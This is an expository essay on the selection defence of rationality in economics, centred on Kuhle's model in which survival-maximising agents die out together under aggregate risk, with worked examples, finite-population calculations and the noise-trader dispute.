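# Does competitive selection eliminate rational agents? Shared risk, survival, and the case for assuming rationality

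## The claim that competition selects for rational agents

The selection defence of rationality is an argument in economics for modelling people and firms as rational even though many of them are not. Economic models commonly assume that a firm chooses whatever brings it the most profit, and that an investor weighs each asset by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. Managers and investors often don't behave this way, but defenders of the assumption reply that competition removes those who choose badly. They argue that a firm that misjudges its costs goes bankrupt, an investor who misjudges the odds loses money to those who judge them better, and eventually the economy behaves as if everyone in it were rational.

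The economist Wolfgang Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, argued that competition instead selects against rational agents. Agents who each maximise their own chance of survival all make the same choice, so one bad event can eliminate them all, while some of the agents who err in different ways survive.

Darwin credited the economist Thomas Malthus with inspiring the theory of natural selection. As Blume and Easley (2008) recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, economists did not make sustained use of the theory until about a century later, in a dispute about firms after the Second World War. Critics of the standard theory of the firm had pointed out that managers lack the information and the tools to work out what one more unit of output would cost and earn. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman each answered that managers need not work it out. The three are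 usually cited together, but they made different claims.

### Alchian, Enke and Friedman on firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by conceding more than the critics had asked for. He argued that when the future is uncertain, the instruction to maximise profit gives no guidance, because every action has a spread of possible profits. One action may have a higher average profit and a wide spread, and another a lower average and a narrow spread. A manager may prefer one spread to the other, but neither is "the maximum". Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, therefore called it nonsensical to ask which action maximises profit.

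Firms survive if they realise positive profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning led to the result. The standard is also relative, and Alchian compared it to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. He remarked that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits".

Alchian first assumed that no one has any foresight, to see how much chance alone could explain. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, and the travellers who keep driving will look wise, although none of them planned anything. Another example, which Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, shows how chance can produce long survival. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours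 a day, and each pair stops once the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's long survival is therefore not evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

An economist can still make predictions in such a world. Suppose wages rise, and every business owner surveyed reports leaving the workforce unchanged. Firms that happen to use little labour per unit of capital now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour falls anyway.

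For this to work, firms must differ from one another, as Alchian said explicitly. He thought much of this variety would come from uncertainty, since people who reason carefully from the best available evidence still reach different judgments. But he also said that imitation reduces variety. Because nobody can calculate the best course, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as the customary markup, the orthodox accounting ratios, or the "proper" amount of advertising. Copying also protects a manager from blame. Alchian used imitation to explain why surviving firms look so alike, and he expected innovators and clumsy imitators to introduce new behaviour.

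He did not pursue what happens when conditions change and everyone in a group has made the same choice. The Chicago example suggests an answer. Suppose the travellers have taken different roads and the petrol moves from one road to another. Some of those who had run out of petrol on the second road can now drive on. If everyone had taken the first road, nobody would be there to use the petrol.

Enke, whom Alchian had thanked for criticism of the paper, made a stronger claim in 1951. He argued that where firms compete actively, rather than operating as isolated monopolies, the only long-run survivors are those that "either through good luck or great skill" have come at least close to their best possible position (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Economists can then predict the industry's behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximise its long-run profits.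 Firms can still survive through luck, but being a little better than a weak rival is no longer enough, because strong competition pushes prices down until only the most efficient firms cover their costs. Blume and Easley point out, however, that selection can work only on the kinds of behaviour that are present, so a profit maximiser cannot win if no firm maximises profit.

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) used selection to defend his view that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. For example, the leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given the positions of its neighbours. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. Both hypotheses predict well, even though neither leaves nor billiard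 players do the calculations. Friedman held that firms likewise behave as if they sought to maximise their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand.

Friedman argued that firms can behave like well-informed maximisers even if the immediate cause of their behaviour is "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". When a firm's behaviour happens to match what such a maximiser would do, the firm prospers and gains the means to expand. When it does not, the firm loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep supplying more. Natural selection thus "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximise, because maximising sums up the conditions for survival. Friedman considered it stronger evidence that economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems and had repeatedly failed to contradict its predictions.

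One can accept all of Alchian's argument and still reject Friedman's conclusion, because if the survivors are lucky, or merely the least bad of a poor field, their behaviour may look nothing like maximisation. Friedman also left open what a successful firm maximises. In a footnote he agreed with Alchian that a firm cannot deliberately maximise profits in advance, and offered "expected returns" as a term that could cover either average money or average utility, where utility is the value the decision-maker attaches to each outcome. He set the difference aside as not basic to a discussion of method, but it matters for survival because a firm that pursues the highest average sum of money may accept a risk of ruin that another firm would refuse.

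### From firms to asset prices

In the 1960s economists applied the same reasoning to the stock market. Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, examined whether a share's past prices help to predict its future ones, and concluded from the data that they do not. One difficulty for this view was that an investor who wrongly thinks a share is cheap may persuade others, and together they can create a bubble by driving the price above its intrinsic value, the value that the company's earnings prospects warrant. Fama answered that sophisticated traders recognise the overpricing, expect the price to come back down, and sell. With enough such traders, the bubble may never start. Fama added that people who are consistently good at anticipating news and judging its effect on intrinsic values will usually make larger profits than others.

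This argument requires skilled traders to have enough money to move prices, but it leaves open how they get it. Paul Cootner had offered an explanation in 1964. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that if any group of traders forecast prices consistently better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight". As a result, prices would move towards true values.

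A failing firm goes out of business, but a bad trader can go on trading for decades with a shrinking share of total wealth, and so less and less effect on prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who began to study selection among traders in 1981, coined the name "market selection hypothesis" for the claim that markets redirect resources towards rational decision-makers. They warned against taking the biology too literally, because a market has no clear counterpart to species or genes and nothing like genetic inheritance. They also noted that economists had long believed in this kind of selection "without any apparent justification", since until recently nobody had examined it formally.

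*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), which models competing trading strategies, still cites Friedman's selection argument as support for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect the available information.

### Four meanings of "rational"

Papers in this debate differ in what they mean by a rational agent. A farmer's choice between two crops illustrates the difference. The farmer needs two sacks of grain to get through the winter. A safe crop yields three sacks every year. A risky crop yields ten sacks in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and good years in fact come half the time.

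If being rational means maximising one's own probability of survival, the farmer should plant the safe crop, because it guarantees survival and the risky crop gives only an even chance. If it means maximising the expected harvest, the farmer should plant the risky crop, which yields five sacks on average, compared with three for the safe crop. Economists usually apply this second standard to a firm's profit, and biologists apply it to an organism's number of offspring.

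Decision theorists more often mean a third thing, the maximisation of expected utility. The farmer attaches a value to each outcome, weights it by how probable he or she thinks it is, and picks the crop with the highest total. The farmer's beliefs must be consistent with one another but need not be true. A farmer convinced that nine years in ten are good may plant the risky crop and be rational in this sense, even if they are not. Blume and Easley use the word this way in their 2008 survey. They show that it implies little by itself, because almost any pattern of asset prices is compatible with a market of such traders if their beliefs are strange enough.

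Economists who want definite predictions about prices therefore also require the beliefs to be correct, which they call rational expectations. The farmer must now put the chance of a good year at one half. The choice of crop still depends on how bad the farmer considers starvation to be compared with how good a surplus is.

Kuhle's rational agents are of the first kind. In his basic model, the action most likely to keep an agent alive is also the one most likely to earn a profit, so he treats the two aims as equivalent. The farmer example shows that they can require different actions. Economists who study asset markets mostly ask about the strongest kind, agents who maximize expected utility and have correct beliefs. A proof that agents of one kind die out or take over does not apply to the other kinds without further argument.

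### What survives, and under which risks

The word "survive" also has several meanings. For an individual firm, survival can mean the chance that it is still in business after a year, or after fifty. Survival can also apply to a type, meaning all the agents who follow the same behavioural rule, even if that rule is to decide by tossing a coin. A type survives if at least one of its members does. Some models treat the population as so large that no single agent counts, and in those a type survives if a positive fraction of it remains. In markets, survival often depends on a trader's share of wealth, which can shrink even as the trader gets richer. If one trader's fortune grows by 2 per cent a year and an equally rich rival's by 5 per cent, then after a century the first trader has about seven times as much wealth as at the start, but only about 5 per cent of their combined wealth.

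The fate of an individual can differ widely from the fate of its type, depending on whether the type's members face their risks separately or together. Kitchen fires are an idiosyncratic risk, which strikes each agent separately. If each of 100,000 households has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire in a given year, there will be about a hundred fires, seldom fewer than 70 or more than 130. A flood is an aggregate risk, which simultaneously strikes everyone who made the same choice. Suppose all 100,000 households build on one flood plain that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding each year. Each household faces the same level of risk as it did from fire, and the average number of losses is still a hundred per year. But in almost every year no houses are lost, and on average once in a thousand years all of them are.

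Suppose a type has a hundred members, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year. If their risks are idiosyncratic, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Now suppose the members of another type each have a 90 per cent chance, but their survival all depends on the same event. Each is nine times as likely to survive as a member of the first type, but the whole type has a 10 per cent chance of dying out that year.

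Shared risk also changes how growth adds up over time. Suppose a fortune alternately doubles and halves:

average factor: (2 + ½) ÷ 2 = 1.25

average logarithm of the factor: (ln 2 + ln ½) ÷ 2 = (0.693 − 0.693) ÷ 2 = 0

The second line gives the right answer, because the fortune keeps going from 100 to 200 and back to 100. It does not grow by 25 per cent a period, as the first line suggests. Growth multiplies the fortune, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms. The same holds if a coin toss decides each period whether the fortune doubles or halves. The log growth rate is the expected logarithm of the factor that multiplies the fortune each period. If this rate is positive, the fortune eventually grows without limit, and if it is negative, the fortune shrinks towards nothing, even if the average factor is above one.

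The result changes if the members of a large population toss separate coins. About half of them double and half of them halve in every period, so the total grows by about 25 per cent each time. Each member faces the same gamble as when the population shares one coin, but a population that shares one coin has no long-run growth. Evolutionary theorists expect natural selection to favour the types with the highest long-run growth rate. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) uses this premise to work out which attitudes to risk should evolve.

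An agent can therefore do everything possible to improve its own prospects and still belong to a type whose prospects are poor. The selection defence rests on the assumption that the success of individuals guarantees the prevalence of their type. Does competition still favour rational agents, in any of the four senses, when agents who reason alike also face the same risks?

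## Why agents who maximise their own survival can die out together

Kuhle introduced his argument with two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. Rational passengers all board the well-maintained ferry, while passengers who cannot tell a good boat from a bad one end up on both. Some of this second group will get across as long as either ferry stays afloat, but none of the rational passengers will if the well-maintained one sinks.

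Suppose the sound ferry sinks on 1 per cent of crossings and the leaking one on 20 per cent, independently of each other. A rational passenger then has a 1 per cent chance of drowning, and a passenger who tosses a coin to pick a boat has a 10.5 per cent chance. But the rational passengers all take the sound ferry, so they all drown on one crossing in a hundred. If there are coin-tossers on each boat, they all drown only when both boats sink, which happens on one crossing in five hundred.

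Kuhle was responding to two common reasons for modelling people as rational. One is the selection defence, which he illustrated with the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that our capacity for logic was "itself the direct outcome of the Darwinian struggle for survival". The other is convenience. A maximisation problem usually has a single solution, so it is easy to say what a rational agent will do, whereas there are countless ways to be irrational. Kuhle argued that having a single solution undermines the selection defence, because it leads all the rational passengers to board the same boat.

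### The two-technology model

In Kuhle's formal model, entrepreneurs choose between two technologies, A and B, in each of infinitely many periods. After they have chosen, chance determines which of two states occurs. In state 0, which has a probability P of more than one half, only those who chose A survive. In state 1, which has probability 1 − P, only those who chose B survive. The survivors choose again in the next period. No new entrepreneurs enter, and those who have failed do not return.

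The entrepreneurs in Kuhle's example economy do not compete with one another, although he wrote that users of the better technology drive the others out of the market. Each entrepreneur has one unit of labour and needs one unit of income to live. The right technology turns the labour into one unit of goods, which sells for enough to live on, and the wrong technology produces nothing. An entrepreneur who picks the wrong technology starves, whatever the others do.

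Each entrepreneur chooses A with a probability φ (phi) between 0 and 1, and those with the same φ belong to the same type. Kuhle's rational agents have φ = 1 and always choose A. Entrepreneurs with φ = 0 always choose B and have the worst chance of survival. Members of the types in between decide separately, as if each tossed a weighted coin. Kuhle assumed a continuum of entrepreneurs of each type, a population so large that exactly a share φ of them choose A and the rest choose B.

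His Proposition 1 states that the φ = 1 and φ = 0 types eventually die out with probability one, while every type in between is certain to have members left at any date. To prove it, take the maximisers first. They all choose A, so they all survive in state 0 and none of them survives in state 1. To last t periods, they need state 0 to occur t times in a row:

probability that the φ = 1 type lasts t periods = P × P × … × P = Pᵗ

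Since P is less than one, this shrinks towards zero as t grows. By the same reasoning, the φ = 0 type survives t periods with probability (1 − P)ᵗ, which shrinks faster.

Now take a type with φ strictly between 0 and 1. In state 0 it keeps the share φ that chose A, and in state 1 it keeps the share 1 − φ that chose B. If state 0 occurs k times in t periods, the fraction of the type that remains is

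φᵏ × (1 − φ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ

Both φ and 1 − φ are greater than zero, so their product is too. The type therefore has members left after every sequence of states.

The following table gives the results for P = 0.6. A maximiser survives a period with probability 0.6. A member of the φ = 0.6 type survives if it chooses A and state 0 occurs or chooses B and state 1 occurs, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

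| Type | Chance that one member survives a period | Chance that the type is still present after ten periods | Average share of members left after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.6% | 0.60% |
| φ = 0.999 | 0.5998 | 100% | 0.60% |
| φ = 0.6 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.14% |
| φ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.10% |
| φ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Each maximiser has the best individual chance of survival, but the group lasts only 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 periods on average, counting the period in which it dies out. The last column gives the maximisers about four times as many survivors as the φ = 0.6 type, but these figures are averages over all possible histories. In about one history in 165, state 1 never occurs in the ten periods and every maximiser is still alive, while in all other histories they are all dead.

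A type can avoid extinction with very little irrationality. If its entrepreneurs each choose the worse technology once in a thousand periods, each has almost exactly the same chance of survival as a maximiser. The type never dies out, although the first occurrence of state 1 removes 99.9 per cent of its members. Proposition 1 therefore does not show that bad reasoning is an advantage, and it does not determine which of the surviving types become most common.

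Kuhle acknowledged that rational agents can do better than the others for a long time. If P were 0.99, the maximisers would last a hundred periods on average and outnumber every other type throughout. An economist who studied the market during that time would find good evidence for the selection defence.

### Investors who hold the same portfolio

The maximisers in this model die because each of them relies on one technology, and a rational agent might be expected to spread the risk. Kuhle therefore built a second model, in which fund managers can divide their money among as many assets as they like. The return on each asset is the sum of a shock that affects the whole market and some noise that affects only that asset:

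return on asset i = θ + ξᵢ

The market shock θ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The noise ξᵢ is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s. A fund closes if its return falls below a minimum, Ymin, which is lower than μ. Rational managers choose the portfolio that gives their fund the best chance of staying open.

If a fund divides its money equally among N assets, the noise partly cancels out, and the variance of its return falls to σ² + s²/N. The fund stays open with probability

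Φ((μ − Ymin) ÷ √(σ² + s²/N))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one is below x. This probability rises with N, so rational managers buy a little of every asset. That removes the noise altogether, and their probability of survival becomes Φ((μ − Ymin)/σ). The 2015 version of the paper misprints this last formula, multiplying by σ instead of dividing by it, which would mean that funds are safer in more volatile markets.

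All rational managers therefore hold the same "market portfolio". Each irrational manager puts all their money into one asset picked at random.

Suppose μ is 2 above the minimum and both standard deviations are 1. A fund with one asset then survives a period with probability 0.921. The probability rises to 0.949 with two assets, 0.972 with ten and 0.977 with full diversification. But the fully diversified funds all earn exactly θ, so they all close whenever the market falls more than 2 below its mean, which happens about once in 44 periods. If the market falls 3 below its mean, about 16 per cent of the single-asset funds still stay open because their one asset beat the market by more than 1.

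Because of this, an average of fewer than three in a hundred single-asset funds last 44 periods. Even so, by Kuhle's Proposition 2, some will remain at any date, while the probability that the rational funds have closed approaches one.

This holds for crashes of any depth only because the noise in an asset's return is normally distributed and so has no upper limit. If the market falls 6 below its mean, about three single-asset funds in 100,000 still survive. But if the noise could add at most 3 to an asset's return, a fall of more than 5 would close every fund, diversified or not.

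Kuhle supported the claim that rational investors all choose the market portfolio by citing the Nobel lecture of William Sharpe, who helped develop the capital asset pricing model. The lecture, *Capital Asset Prices With and Without Negative Holdings* (Sharpe 1990), considers investors who agree about the expected returns and risks of all assets but differ in how much risk they will tolerate. If there is a riskless asset, each investor combines it with the market portfolio. Cautious investors hold more of the riskless asset, and bolder ones borrow to buy more of the market portfolio. They all hold risky assets in the same proportions but in different amounts, so a crash could ruin those who borrowed without ruining the cautious investors. Sharpe also showed that if investors can neither borrow nor sell short, even the proportions may differ, unless everyone has the same tolerance for risk.

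Kuhle's fund managers have no riskless asset. If they had one that paid more than Ymin, the rational managers could put everything into it and never close. If it paid less, they would still fail together. Suppose a fund must earn more than 3 per cent to stay open and can borrow at 1 per cent. If it invests only its own money, it needs the market to return more than 3 per cent. If it borrows and invests the same amount again, anything above 2 per cent is enough, because twice 2 per cent less 1 per cent interest is 3 per cent. Managers who care only about staying open would therefore all borrow as much as they could, and a bad enough year would close all their funds at once.

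Kuhle noted that his entrepreneurs have no safe option either. He discussed what would happen if they had one and if successful risk-takers had more offspring. Rational agents who maximised their expected number of offspring might all take the same risk and die together, as before. Those who maximised their own survival would choose the safe option. They would not die out, but their share of the population would keep shrinking as types that mixed the safe and risky options reproduced faster. This result depends on how fast each type grows.

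### What Kuhle thought the model explains

Kuhle suggested three uses for the result, the first of them in game theory. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed testing the solutions of games by supposing that players occasionally "tremble" and make a move they did not intend. Critics have called this assumption arbitrary. In Kuhle's model, the only agents left in the long run are those who sometimes choose the worse action, so trembling is a result of the model rather than an assumption. But Selten studied what happens as the mistakes become vanishingly rare, whereas Proposition 1 puts no limit on how common they are. An entrepreneur who chooses the worse technology nine times in ten also belongs to a surviving type.

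Kuhle also used the model to explain why people persistently disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people cannot hold different opinions if they start from the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In Kuhle's variant of the model, every agent lives for one period, and those who choose correctly have one child. A child of the φ type has probability φ of believing that A is the better bet. Otherwise it believes that B is, and in either case it acts on its belief. In every generation a share φ of the type chooses A and the rest choose B, and everyone knows that others disagree. This is compatible with Aumann's theorem because the agents start from different beliefs. Kuhle showed that selection would not remove families that produce such varied opinions, but he did not explain how those families arise.

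Finally, Kuhle suggested that the model supports group selection, the much-disputed idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a group, even if it harms the individuals who have it. Biologists have usually explained group selection by altruism or a shared good. Kuhle pointed out that his model requires neither, since an entrepreneur who chooses B does nothing for anyone else.

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) had already published a very similar example in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, which Kuhle does not cite, and interpreted it differently. In their example, each generation has an 80 per cent chance of sunshine and a 20 per cent chance of rain. One action produces three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. The sunshine action produces 2.4 offspring on average and the rain action 0.6. But if the weather is the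 same for everyone, a type that always chooses the sunshine action dies out in the first rainy generation.

Zhang and colleagues argued that this is ordinary natural selection acting on individuals whose risks are correlated. Individuals who behave alike live or die together, so they look like a group even if they never interact. Zhang and colleagues still thought selection under correlated risk might be common enough to deserve its own name. Their interpretation fits Kuhle's model well, since the members of a type share only a rule for choosing, and the type survives only because some of its members do.

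When Kuhle's paper appeared in the journal *Algorithmic Finance* in 2016, he had changed "rational agents" in the abstract to "individually rational agents", which leaves room for calling the survivors' behaviour rational in some other sense. Few economists seem to have taken up the argument. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists no published reply and only two papers that cite his. One, on credit-card debt in Taiwan, cites the 2015 version. The other is Kuhle's own. *An Equilibrium Model with Computationally Constrained Agents* (Kuhle, 2016) studies firms that can only approximate future prices, and it cites the journal version as one of several evolutionary models in which biases emerge without the modeller assuming them.

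### Which premises carry the result

Kuhle's conclusion depends on more than the fact that rational agents think alike. The two-technology model has the following premises:

1. The same action is best for every rational agent.
2. The risk is aggregate, and the wrong action leaves no survivors.
3. An agent cannot hedge by dividing its resources between actions.
4. Elimination is final, and no new agents enter.
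5. Agents who err do so independently of one another.
6. Each type contains a continuum of agents.
7. The payoff from an action does not depend on how many agents choose it.
8. Agents inherit their behaviour and never learn.
9. In every state, at least one action succeeds.

The model's other features do not weaken its conclusion. The value of P affects only how long the maximisers last, and the types need not start out equally large. Kuhle also assumed that reasoning uses no resources. This assumption favours the rational agents, so dropping it would strengthen his conclusion.

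Maximisers die out together only because the risk is aggregate. If each entrepreneur faced a separate draw of the state, then with P = 0.6, 60 per cent of the maximisers would survive each period, compared with 52 per cent of the φ = 0.6 type, and the maximisers would permanently outnumber every other type. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal in their example when each individual has its own weather.

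Kuhle's claim that the maximisers die out requires that no user of A survives state 1. If one in a million survived through private luck, the maximisers would shrink to a millionth of their size each time state 1 occurred, while the φ = 0.6 type would shrink to about 40 per cent. A millionth of a continuum is still a positive mass, so by the standard of Proposition 1 the maximisers would become extremely rare compared with the others but never die out.

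The result depends just as much on the ban on hedging. An entrepreneur with one unit of labour gains nothing by splitting it, because half a unit of income is not enough to live on. But an entrepreneur with two units could put one into each technology and have enough to live on in either state. Entrepreneurs who maximise survival would then split their labour and live for ever. In the portfolio model, every asset carries the full market shock, so no combination of assets reduces it. The argument therefore applies best to risks that people cannot divide or insure against.

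Rational agents will also spread out if an action becomes less attractive as more of them choose it. If the sound ferry grew more dangerous as it filled up, rational passengers would board it only until it was as risky as the leaking one, and the rest would take the leaking one. Prices can have a similar effect. Suppose P is 0.6 and hardly anyone uses technology B. In state 1, only those few have goods to sell, and they might get twice the usual price. B would then earn 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, and A only 0.6. Entrepreneurs who wanted the highest average profit would switch to B, even though A still offered the better chance of survival. Kuhle wrote that his example could be extended to include elastic demand. But he equated survival with profit by considering the chance of making any profit at all, and when prices respond to supply, the action most likely to make a profit may not have the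 highest average profit.

Rational agents also won't all make the same choice if they have different evidence. Alchian expected careful people to reach different judgments about an uncertain future, and a group of such people is already diversified.

The irrational agents survive only if their mistakes differ. If all members of the φ = 0.6 type followed the same coin toss, they would all choose the same technology, and the whole type would survive each period with probability 0.52. It would last about 2.1 periods on average, less than the maximisers' 2.5. Investors who talk one another into a bubble, like those Fama described, all make the same mistake, so their irrationality does not protect them.

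Elimination is seldom final in a real economy, because new firms open and the manager of a failed fund may start another. If some of the newcomers were maximisers, state 1 would eliminate maximisers only until the next ones arrived.

Learning would not help the existing maximisers, who already know the odds and do not survive state 1 to learn from it, but it could harm the other types. After a long run of state 0, entrepreneurs who kept records would see that A usually succeeds and would choose it more often, and others would copy them. The variety that had protected these types would gradually disappear, and state 1 would kill far more of them when it next occurred.

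The premise that some action always succeeds can fail, because both ferries can sink on the same crossing. If each period carried a 1 per cent chance of a third state in which users of both A and B died, every type would eventually die out. Those that erred would still usually outlast the maximisers, but they would no longer be certain to have members left at any date.

That certainty also depends on the continuum of agents. In the two-technology model, every type loses members and gains none, and only an infinitely large type can keep shrinking forever without losing its last member.

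## Whether the result holds in a finite population

Kuhle's Proposition 1, that types which sometimes err never die out, requires an infinite number of agents. In a finite population, a shrinking type is eventually reduced to a few agents, each of whom either picks the right technology or dies, so the type can die out.

Kuhle acknowledged that the population in his model declines over time, but he did not calculate how fast. Suppose again that P = 0.6, and take the type with φ = 0.6. State 0 leaves about 60 per cent of its members alive and state 1 about 40 per cent. In a typical history state 0 occurs in 60 per cent of periods, so:

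log growth rate: 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673

typical factor per period: e^(−0.673) = 0.51

A million such agents would shrink to about one after 20 periods. Eight billion would last about 34 periods, because each extra period requires roughly twice as many agents at the start. The decline would stop only if survivors had enough offspring to replace those who die.

### The chance that anyone is left

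Kuhle's paper does not contain the following calculation, but it uses only his assumptions and a finite number of agents, N. One agent with φ = 0.6 survives a period with probability 0.52, and so survives t periods with probability 0.52ᵗ. The chance that at least one of N agents survives cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances:

chance that the φ = 0.6 type has a survivor ≤ N × 0.52ᵗ

The maximisers all live or die together, so their number makes no difference:

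chance that the maximisers have a survivor = 0.6ᵗ

However large N is, 0.6ᵗ eventually exceeds N × 0.52ᵗ, because N × 0.52ᵗ falls by 13 per cent relative to 0.6ᵗ each period. For a million agents, this takes 97 periods. In the long run, then, the maximisers are the type more likely to have a survivor, the opposite of what Proposition 1 implies.

The table gives the chances for a million agents of each type.

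| Periods | Maximisers have a survivor | φ = 0.6 type has a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 165 | almost certain |
| 20 | 1 in 27,000 | 72% |
| 30 | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 330 |
| 50 | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 160 million |
| 97 | 1 in 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1 in 3.5 × 10²¹ |

By the time the maximisers take the lead, both types are almost certainly extinct. The maximisers still die out first in nearly every history, because they outlast the others only if the last φ = 0.6 agent dies during an unbroken run of state 0 from the start. Such a run kills about 40 per cent of the φ = 0.6 agents each period, so a million of them would take about 27 periods to die out, and a run that long has a probability of about one in a million.

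The reversal occurs because the benefit of variety is limited. The maximisers' survivors are concentrated in very few histories, in which all million are alive, while the φ = 0.6 type spreads its survivors over many. This makes the φ = 0.6 type at most N times as likely to have a survivor as any one of its members. But each member is slightly less likely to survive than a maximiser, and this disadvantage compounds every period until it exceeds any fixed N.

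A finite population also needs more than a trace of irrationality to survive for long. If a million agents each choose the worse technology once in a thousand periods, the first occurrence of state 1 leaves about a thousand of them, the second leaves about one, and the third almost certainly leaves none. The type lasts about 6.5 periods on average, compared with 2.5 for the maximisers and about 20 for the φ = 0.6 type.

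The result holds up less well in Kuhle's portfolio model. Suppose there are a thousand single-asset funds, with the same chances of survival as before (0.921 a period, against 0.977 for a fully diversified fund). In a typical history, only about one is left after 70 periods, when the diversified funds still have a one-in-five chance of being open. After 118 periods at the latest, the diversified funds are more likely than the single-asset funds to have survivors, and their chance is still about 7 per cent. So in this model the rational investors can overtake the others while both still have a real chance of survival.

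### Why the order of the limits matters

Proposition 1 and the finite calculation give different answers because they let the number of agents and the number of periods grow in a different order. For any fixed number of periods, the chance that at least one φ = 0.6 agent survives approaches one as the number of such agents grows, so the limit is still one if the number of periods then grows. But if the number of periods grows first, the chance approaches zero for any fixed number of agents, and adding more agents afterwards doesn't change that limit.

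An agent who survives t periods has made the right choice t times in a row. There are 2ᵗ possible sequences of right choices, about a million for 20 periods and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A group is sure to contain someone with the right sequence only if it has at least one member for each possible sequence. Any finite group eventually has too few members for this, whereas an infinite group covers every sequence from the start.

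The same problem arises with fortunes that grow by random percentages. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, studied the average of N such fortunes, each with its own luck. In their model the logarithm of a fortune after time t is

(μ − σ²/2) × t + σ × W(t)

where μ is the growth rate of the expected fortune, σ measures the size of the fluctuations, and W(t) is the accumulated luck, a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation √t. With their values, μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, the expected fortune grows at 5 per cent a period while a typical one shrinks at 5 per cent.

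If N goes to infinity before time does, the average fortune grows at 5 per cent for ever. But Peters and Klein proved that the average of any finite number of fortunes eventually shrinks at 5 per cent. The average cannot exceed the largest fortune, and to keep growing faster than a typical fortune, the largest would need luck that increases in proportion to time. The best luck among N members grows only about as fast as the square root of time, so its contribution to growth per period approaches zero.

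Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, estimated when the change comes:

crossover time = 2 × ln N ÷ σ²

Before this crossover time, the average behaves roughly as it would in an infinite group. Afterwards, the luckiest member's fortune makes up most of the total, and the growth rate of the average falls towards that of a typical fortune. With σ² = 0.2, a group of 256 reaches the crossover after about 55 periods and a group of a million after about 138. Each doubling of the group adds about seven periods, so even a vast increase in size delays the crossover only a little.

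### The same dispute about noise traders

Economists had argued about the order of these limits long before Kuhle's paper, in a dispute over noise traders, who mistake noise for information and trade on it. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) challenged the view that such traders must lose their money to rational ones. In Blume and Easley's description of the model, returns have a shared part and an asset-specific part, as in Kuhle's portfolio model. The noise traders underestimate how much the asset-specific part varies, so they take on too much of that risk and earn a higher expected return for it.

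De Long and colleagues concluded that noise traders who do not affect prices can come to hold most of the wealth, even though they take excessive risks and consume more. They accepted that a noise trader picked at random would almost certainly end up with a falling share of total wealth, but argued that a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share.

Blume and Easley called this a misuse of the law of large numbers, and built a simpler model to show why. It has N informed traders and N noise traders, who in the simplest case start with equal wealth. Each trader bets on a separate coin, and every coin lands heads with the same probability p. The informed traders know p, and the noise traders believe in a more extreme probability q. In each period, traders save part of their wealth and divide the savings between bets on heads and tails. The winning bet pays back twice the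 stake.

Traders with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their wealth equally, split their savings between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6 and the noise traders believe it is 0.8. An informed trader's savings then grow by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 after heads and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 after tails. Both groups save the same share of their wealth, so the savings rate doesn't affect the comparison.

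| | After heads | After tails | Average factor | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Noise trader | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

If N goes to infinity first, luck averages out within each group. The noise traders' total wealth then grows by 12 per cent a period and the informed traders' by 4 per cent, so the noise traders end up with almost everything. If time goes to infinity first, the informed traders end up with almost everything. When each informed trader is paired with a noise trader, the informed trader's wealth grows about 11 per cent a period faster in the long run, so the ratio of the informed trader's wealth to the noise trader's goes to infinity with probability one. With a finite number of pairs, this ratio eventually exceeds any given level in all of them, and so does the ratio of the two groups' total wealth.

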